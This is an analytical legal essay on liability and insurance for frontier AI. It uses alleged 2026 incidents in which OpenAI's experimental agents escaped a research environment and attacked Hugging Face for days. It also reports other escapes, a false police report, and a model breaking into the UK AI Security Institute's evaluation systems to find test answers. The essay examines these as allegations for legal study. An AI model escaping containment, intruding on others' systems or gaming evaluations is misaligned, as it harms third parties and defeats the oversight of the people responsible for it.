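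The insurance market has moved partly in the opposite direction. In 2025, the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for some policies covering executives' decisions and professional mistakes. Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies starting in January 2026. Because Verisk's exclusions are optional, they do not prove that AI is uninsurable. But a business's ordinary policy may no longer cover injuries caused by a frontier model it uses, which may leave victims with fewer solvent defendants to sue.

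Insurers have good reason to be cautious about AI, because a flaw in a widely used model could injure thousands of policyholders' customers on the same day. House fires are mostly independent, so an insurer can use premiums from many houses to pay for a few fires. Logue (2026) argues in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* that whether a business should be strictly liable depends on the nature of the residual risk, who can reduce it and who can insure it. He would not make AI financial advisers liable for market losses, because those losses are correlated and uninsurable and the advisers cannot control them.

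On that approach, strict liability seems easier to justify for individual injuries from chatbots than for a worldwide cyberattack. But developers could do much more to prevent a cyberattack than a financial adviser could to prevent a market crash, and giving them less responsibility for an attack because it is so destructive would be odd. The difficulty of insuring against such an attack is a better reason to limit how much private insurance the law requires than to return to negligence.

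A compulsory insurance law would stop development if no insurer would sell the required policy. Congress faced a similar shortage after the September 11, 2001 attacks, when many insurers began to exclude terrorism. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 required insurers to offer the coverage and committed the federal government to sharing very large losses. A government guarantee could make AI insurance available in the same way. However, taxpayers would then bear part of the risk, and developers would pay for the guarantee only if the government charged them.

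### The nuclear model

Nuclear power is the main precedent for combining strict liability with compulsory insurance. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because companies would not build reactors if one accident could bankrupt them, and private insurers would not cover the full risk.

The act provides two layers of compensation for victims. In 2024, the operator of a large reactor had to carry $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident cost more than that, the operators of all the large reactors in the country had to contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, including a surcharge, in annual installments. With about 95 reactors, the two layers together came to roughly $16 billion. Liability stopped there, although Congress promised to consider further compensation. In the most serious accidents, operators must also give up the defense that they took reasonable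 care.

The private insurance has paid every claim so far. Three Mile Island, the 1979 accident at a Pennsylvania reactor, cost insurers about $71 million, far less than the shared layer could have provided. The scheme has never faced the kind of catastrophe that justified it, so its record cannot show whether $16 billion would be enough.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) draws on this precedent to argue for strict liability for frontier developers, backed by compulsory insurance. It places responsibility on developers because the businesses that operate a model can do less to prevent harm as the model becomes more autonomous, or as the developer comes to know more about it than they do. Making one company liable would also simplify insurance, because the businesses in the supply chain would not each need a policy for the same disaster.

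A similar arrangement could raise a large sum for AI victims because there are few frontier developers and several are very rich. If five companies each promised to pay $10 billion after a catastrophe, victims could collect $50 billion. But the company that caused the catastrophe would pay only a fifth of the total, so the arrangement would compensate victims better than it deterred that company. Each company would have a strong reason to check the others' safety practices. After Three Mile Island, nuclear operators created an organization to inspect one another's plants, but they sell electricity in different places and have little to lose by sharing safety information. Frontier developers compete directly and guard their methods closely, so they may be less willing to allow such inspections.

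The cap is also a subsidy, because companies do not pay for harm above it. Like the subsidy that negligence gives careful developers, it would be largest for the most dangerous models. A developer whose worst possible accident would cost less than the cap would get no subsidy from it.

Reactors also differ from AI models in how closely the government supervises them. A reactor needs a federal license before it can operate, and government inspectors work at the site. Price-Anderson therefore only has to pay for the accidents that this supervision fails to prevent. If lawmakers copied the insurance without the licensing, AI insurers would have to do much of the regulators' work, with far less information about what they were insuring. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) treats nuclear power as an example of managing rare catastrophes by regulating how organizations govern themselves, and notes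 that scholars disagree about how closely AI law should follow such industries.

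## The 2026 break-ins by AI agents, analyzed under each rule

OpenAI could presumably pay for the damage its agents did to Hugging Face in July 2026, so that break-in shows how the liability rules differ when the defendant is solvent. California sued OpenAI over it on November 16. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that agents running on experimental models got out of a research environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. Hundreds of agents took part, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The state has not yet had to prove these allegations.

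Anthropic, Meta and Google also disclosed that their models had entered outside companies' systems during tests. OpenAI told California that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing, although IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are the company's own reports, not confirmed attacks. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists an attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police among the incidents.

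Suppose Hugging Face sued OpenAI in California for $3 million (an invented figure), most of it spent finding out what the agents had done.

### Foreseeability and breach

Hugging Face would have a stronger negligence claim than most victims of AI misuse, because no human criminal came between OpenAI and the attack. Foreseeability should not be difficult to prove either. The state alleges that OpenAI knew its models could find unknown weaknesses in networks and carry out attacks on their own, and that the models often took destructive or deceptive steps to finish a task.

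OpenAI's best reply is that nobody had seen so many agents do this together. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) quotes an August post in which OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for the world, which suggests the company regarded it as new. But OpenAI needed to foresee only the general kind of harm, not how many agents would take part. California also alleges that OpenAI's models had taken non-public data from Australian government websites in June. If OpenAI knew or should have known about that by July, it already had warning of this kind of harm.

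Breach is more complicated. Removing safeguards during experiments, which the state criticizes, was probably not careless in itself, because testers cannot learn what a thief could do with a model that refuses to hack. But it did make containment and monitoring more important, and the state alleges that both were poor. It claims that for weeks before the attack OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. A jury would not need technical training to understand why it matters that the attack lasted more than two days and that the victim noticed it first.

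Hugging Face would still have to show that a particular omission caused its losses. For example, if a good alarm would have stopped the attack after six hours, but Hugging Face would still have spent perhaps $2 million investigating, then the missing alarm caused only $1 million of a $3 million loss. If OpenAI had acted on the earlier signs, however, it might have prevented the whole loss. The most valuable evidence would therefore be about what OpenAI's staff saw in the weeks before July.

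Under Ramakrishnan's proposed malfunction rule, Hugging Face could reach a jury even without that evidence, because a person who did what the agents did would have committed a crime. The rule fits this case unusually well because the agents were not following a criminal's instructions, so a court would not have to decide whether a tricked safeguard counts as a malfunction.

In California, OpenAI could not argue that the agents acted autonomously, but it could argue that Hugging Face's own security was careless. Mondaq's *California Eliminates The "Autonomous AI" Defense* explains that the statute barring the first argument still allows evidence of comparative fault. If a jury assigned 20% of the fault to Hugging Face, a $3 million award would fall to $2.4 million.

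### Later safety changes as evidence

A spokesperson quoted by IBTimes UK said that after the attack OpenAI strengthened safeguards across its research systems, reviewed its models' activity more broadly and published its findings. In federal court, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence would largely prevent Hugging Face from using these steps to argue to a jury that OpenAI could have acted earlier. Under the rule, a plaintiff cannot prove negligence, a product defect or the need for a warning by pointing to later measures that would have made the harm less likely. California's rule is similar for negligence. The purpose is to avoid punishing a company for making itself safer.

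The federal rule has important limits:

- If OpenAI claimed that better monitoring had been impractical, Hugging Face could use the later monitoring to prove that it was feasible.
- The rule covers only measures taken after the injury. If OpenAI changed its systems after the June intrusion, Hugging Face could use those changes in a case about July.
- Many courts distinguish a repair from the investigation that led to it, so OpenAI's published findings might be admissible even though the new safeguards were not.
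- Courts often admit changes made by someone other than the defendant. A company that sued Anthropic over a different break-in might therefore be able to cite OpenAI's improvements.

The distinction between repairs and investigations discourages companies from publishing what went wrong. OpenAI can install new safeguards with little risk that a jury will hear about them, but an honest explanation of why it needed them could become the plaintiff's strongest evidence. The most cautious legal advice would be to fix the problem and publish as little as possible. Incident-reporting laws such as SB 53 limit that option, but only for the incidents they cover.

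### Investigation costs and copied data

Proving compensable harm might be harder than proving carelessness. Negligence law generally does not compensate pure economic loss, and reading a file without changing it does not obviously damage property. Porcaro also describes the data taken from Hugging Face as fairly benign answers to a test of hacking ability.

Hugging Face's lawyers would therefore look for files that the agents had altered or servers they had disabled. If a court accepted these as damaged property, the company could recover the cost of repairing them and of finding out which ones needed repair. The cost of the rest of the investigation would be harder to recover. The value of the copied answers would also be harder to recover because the company still has them, although a test is worth less once the models it is meant to measure have had access to the answers.

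Hugging Face could also ask for an exception. The usual worry about unlimited claims is weaker here because the agents attacked particular companies, and letting those companies recover would not mean letting everyone who does business with them recover too. This is a good argument for letting the direct target of an intrusion recover its response costs, but a California court would have to recognize a new special relationship between strangers to allow it.

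Under computer-crime statutes, Hugging Face could recover its investigation costs from a human hacker but perhaps not from OpenAI, which built and ran the AI agent. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a victim with at least $5,000 in losses in a year sue a hacker for the cost of responding to an intrusion, and California has a similar law. Both require intentional or knowing access, however, and OpenAI's employees apparently intended only to run a test. The federal act also rules out suits over negligently designed software. California bars defendants from blaming the AI, but removing that defense does not establish the required intent.

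Ramakrishnan proposes a duty to prevent AI agents from doing anything that would be a crime or intentional tort if a human did it. That duty would cover this loss if courts extended it to expenses like these. Of the reforms scholars have suggested, it would change the outcome of this case the most.

### The attack as an abnormally dangerous activity

Two of the usual objections to strict liability also do not fit the July attack. OpenAI had not sold or released the experimental models, so the rule protecting sellers does not apply. Few organizations run tests in which agents with reduced safeguards try to hack, so OpenAI could not easily call the activity common. The attack also closely resembles *Rylands*, because in both cases something dangerous escaped the defendant's control and reached someone who had no part in the activity.

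The harder question for strict liability is whether the danger would have remained if OpenAI had taken reasonable care. Hugging Face's negligence and strict liability claims conflict on this point. The more convincingly it proves that OpenAI used a flawed test environment and missed obvious warnings, the more the incident resembles the tank car leak in *Indiana Harbor*, which ordinary care would have prevented. A plaintiff may plead both claims, but its expert witness would have trouble testifying before a jury that containment was simple after telling the judge it was impossible.

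The incidents at other leading developers could mean that no reasonable amount of care is enough to keep agents under control, or that the whole industry was careless, as the tug owners were in *The T.J. Hooper*. Porcaro mentions a more useful incident, in which a model tried to break into the evaluation systems of the UK's AI Security Institute to find answers to a test that was impossible to pass. The institute does not compete to sell models, so commercial pressure cannot explain the attempt. The incident suggests that the tendency to attempt break-ins is common, but not that good containment cannot stop it. Escapes that continued after developers had seriously improved their containment would be much better evidence that care is not enough.

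The lack of physical harm is a more immediate obstacle to strict liability, which requires both that the activity create a risk of physical harm and that the plaintiff have suffered some. Hugging Face might satisfy the first requirement by showing that the same agents could have disabled a hospital, but it would fail the second unless it could prove damage to its property. Without that proof, strict liability would leave it no better off than negligence, even if the judge agreed that OpenAI's testing was abnormally dangerous.

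### Product claims and vicarious liability

A products liability claim would have little chance of succeeding, because OpenAI had not distributed the experimental models commercially. The state itself says these models lacked protections that OpenAI includes in its public models, so Hugging Face could not use the attack to prove that ChatGPT was defective.

Vicarious liability would fit the facts much better. The party-supplies agent in Ramakrishnan's example strayed from its task to commit fraud, but these agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face to complete theirs. An employer can be liable when an employee breaks the law to finish an assignment, even if the employer had forbidden it. OpenAI was both the developer and the user, so a court would not have to decide which of the two the agents were working for.

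Hugging Face would still need to identify a tort that the agents would have committed if they were human. The obvious candidate is trespass to chattels, which means interfering with someone else's movable property. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a former employee sent critical e-mails to thousands of Intel's workers. The California Supreme Court rejected Intel's claim because the messages had not damaged its computers or impaired how they worked. Hugging Face would have a stronger claim than Intel if the agents took control of its servers, but it might not if they only copied files.

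The results would be quite different if the agents had attacked a hospital and a patient had died:

| Claim | Hugging Face, with mainly investigation costs | Family of a patient who died in a similar attack |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Strong evidence of carelessness, but much of the loss may be unrecoverable | Strong |
| Abnormally dangerous activity | Fails without property damage | Plausible if the judge finds that care could not remove the danger |
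| Products liability | Fails because OpenAI had not distributed the models | Fails for the same reason |
| Vicarious liability | Possible if the agents impaired its systems, but courts have not accepted the theory | Possible, but courts have not accepted the theory |

### The argument that advanced AI is ultrahazardous

Porcaro wrote within weeks of the attack and used it as his main example. He begins with developers' own statements that their models are quickly getting better at exploiting security flaws, partly because developers train them for such work. Guardrails are possible but will be imperfect, because the models are complex, accept almost any input and do not always respond the same way. He concludes that advanced AI creates a risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove, the kind of risk that traditionally justifies holding blasters strictly liable.

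He also argues that negligence may require judges and juries to interpret cutting-edge research to decide what a reasonable developer would have done, which strict liability would avoid. He expects large financial penalties to produce better safeguards than voluntary meetings between companies and officials. Because tort law is state law, a state legislature could adopt strict liability without waiting for Congress.

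Porcaro's last point is his strongest because a statute could also remove the physical-harm requirement, which he concedes is a problem. His main argument is too broad because care cannot fully remove the risks of driving or of almost any other activity. Under the Restatement, the remaining risk must be highly significant, and showing that requires evidence about how often well-contained agents would escape and what they would do. The July attack provides little of that evidence because, by Porcaro's own account, OpenAI tested the model with few safeguards. The attack is therefore a better example of negligence than of danger that remains despite reasonable care.

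Ramakrishnan's concern about benefits to outsiders applies to tests as well as products. When a developer discovers that its model can break into a hospital, hospitals and competing developers can benefit from the discovery without paying for it. Strict liability for testing would make such discoveries more expensive for the developer. It might respond by building better containment, as Porcaro hopes, or by testing less and releasing a model whose abilities it understands poorly. A legislature could reduce the incentive to test less by applying strict liability to release and ordinary operation too, so that skipping tests would not let a developer escape it.

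The DT Next editorial *Product liability* makes a similar comparison with dangerous activities and says that hacked companies should sue. It cites Choi on the early strict liability rule for aircraft, which is a useful precedent for a new and poorly understood technology but mainly covered physical damage on the ground. The editorial is too optimistic when it says that hacked companies have recourse similar to that of a widow suing over a shooting or a mother suing over her son's suicide. Those plaintiffs are suing over deaths, so they do not have to overcome the rule against recovering pure economic loss.

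### The nonprofits' suit to freeze development

The broadest suit to rely on the break-ins seeks an injunction, not compensation for them. On November 12, 2026, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. The plaintiffs asked the court to bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their most capable current model. They also want an order against AI systems that direct AI research autonomously, according to Nagle's *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development*.

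The suit makes a single claim, under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a plaintiff challenge a business practice that breaks some other law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

- using AI systems to develop better ones, known as recursive self-improvement;
- building AI that is as capable as people, or far more capable (superintelligence);
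- deploying advanced models that could cause a catastrophe;
- deploying models that break into other people's computers;
- deploying models that their developers may lose control of.

The plaintiffs argue that this conduct is a public nuisance and violates California's policies on safe frontier development and unauthorized computer access. The hacking claim has the clearest basis in existing law. The claims about self-improvement and superintelligence depend much more on predictions.

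The plaintiffs seek an injunction partly because the statute does not let private parties recover damages. They could not claim much anyway, because they do not allege that the agents broke into the plaintiffs' computers. They also want to prevent harm that no later payment could repair. Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, which reproduces their press release, says they do not want to wait for a mass casualty event. Their complaint quotes a securities filing in which Anthropic warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If that is right, damages after such an incident would be a poor substitute for preventing it.

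The plaintiffs must first show that they lost money or property because of the practice, which this statute has required of private plaintiffs since 2004. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, an Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News, reports that the groups say they diverted resources from other work to deal with the threat. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), where a doctors' group had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy. The argument is weaker for an organization that already campaigned about dangerous AI, because a court may think it was doing its usual work.

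The plaintiffs rely heavily on executives' statements. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. His estimate shows that Anthropic's leadership takes the danger seriously, but it doesn't measure the harm Anthropic's next model would do. A judge deciding whether to prohibit that model would want evidence about the model itself. The allegation that the companies have no reliable way to control their systems is more useful, because the break-ins support it.

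A complete freeze would also be hard to enforce. One model may be better than another at coding and worse at biology, so the parties would argue about which was more capable. Developers would say that California's legislature chose safety frameworks and incident reports in SB 53 instead of a ban, and that a judge should not override that choice. The plaintiffs could answer that SB 53 does not authorize anyone to break into other people's computers. A narrower order, requiring independent checks on containment before a company tests hacking agents, would be easier to connect to the July attack and to enforce.

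CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that some of the defendants' leaders, Sam Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk, voiced support for an industrywide slowdown. But Bot Mutiny notes another suit alleging that several developers illegally agreed to slow down. A court order to slow down would avoid that legal risk, though no company has said it would welcome one. As of the day after the nonprofits sued, Bot Mutiny had found no response from any defendant and no ruling.

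### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

The state's case against OpenAI, filed four days later, has a firmer factual basis because it concerns events that have happened. It also relies on unfair competition and public nuisance. The attorney general does not have to prove that the state lost money and can ask for civil penalties as well as an injunction. IBTimes UK reports that he wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, plus the return of any money OpenAI gained through the alleged misconduct.

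The penalties could be small or very large, depending on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted each of 80 incidents once against each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000. But the state also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about how safely it develops its models, and a court might count each misleading communication separately. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for hundreds of thousands of violations in its deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh.

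The nuisance claim could raise the debate over negligence and strict liability indirectly. Under the Second Restatement, someone who unintentionally interferes with the public can still be liable for a nuisance if the conduct was negligent, reckless or abnormally dangerous. The state mostly alleges carelessness, so a judge could rule for it without deciding whether the tests were abnormally dangerous. OpenAI would probably argue that a few intrusions into private companies did not affect the public, and the state's best response is its examples involving government databases.

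A judgment for California would not compensate Hugging Face for its investigation. It could still help a later plaintiff, because courts sometimes bar a defendant from disputing a fact already decided against it at trial. A finding that OpenAI had ignored signs of escape would help every company whose systems its agents entered. But most cases of this kind settle, and a settlement without admissions would provide no such finding.

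The companies whose systems were broken into have been less visible in court. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*, a Reuters story, describes Florida's pending motion to restrict OpenAI's development and suits by eight other states, but no claim by any of these companies. They may have little economic reason to sue. A company that spent a few million dollars on an investigation would face an expensive trial, uncertain damages and embarrassing questions about its own security, and it may depend on the developer as a customer or supplier. It would have good reason to accept a private payment instead, which would leave the law on escaped agents undecided until an agent injures somebody or destroys something more valuable.
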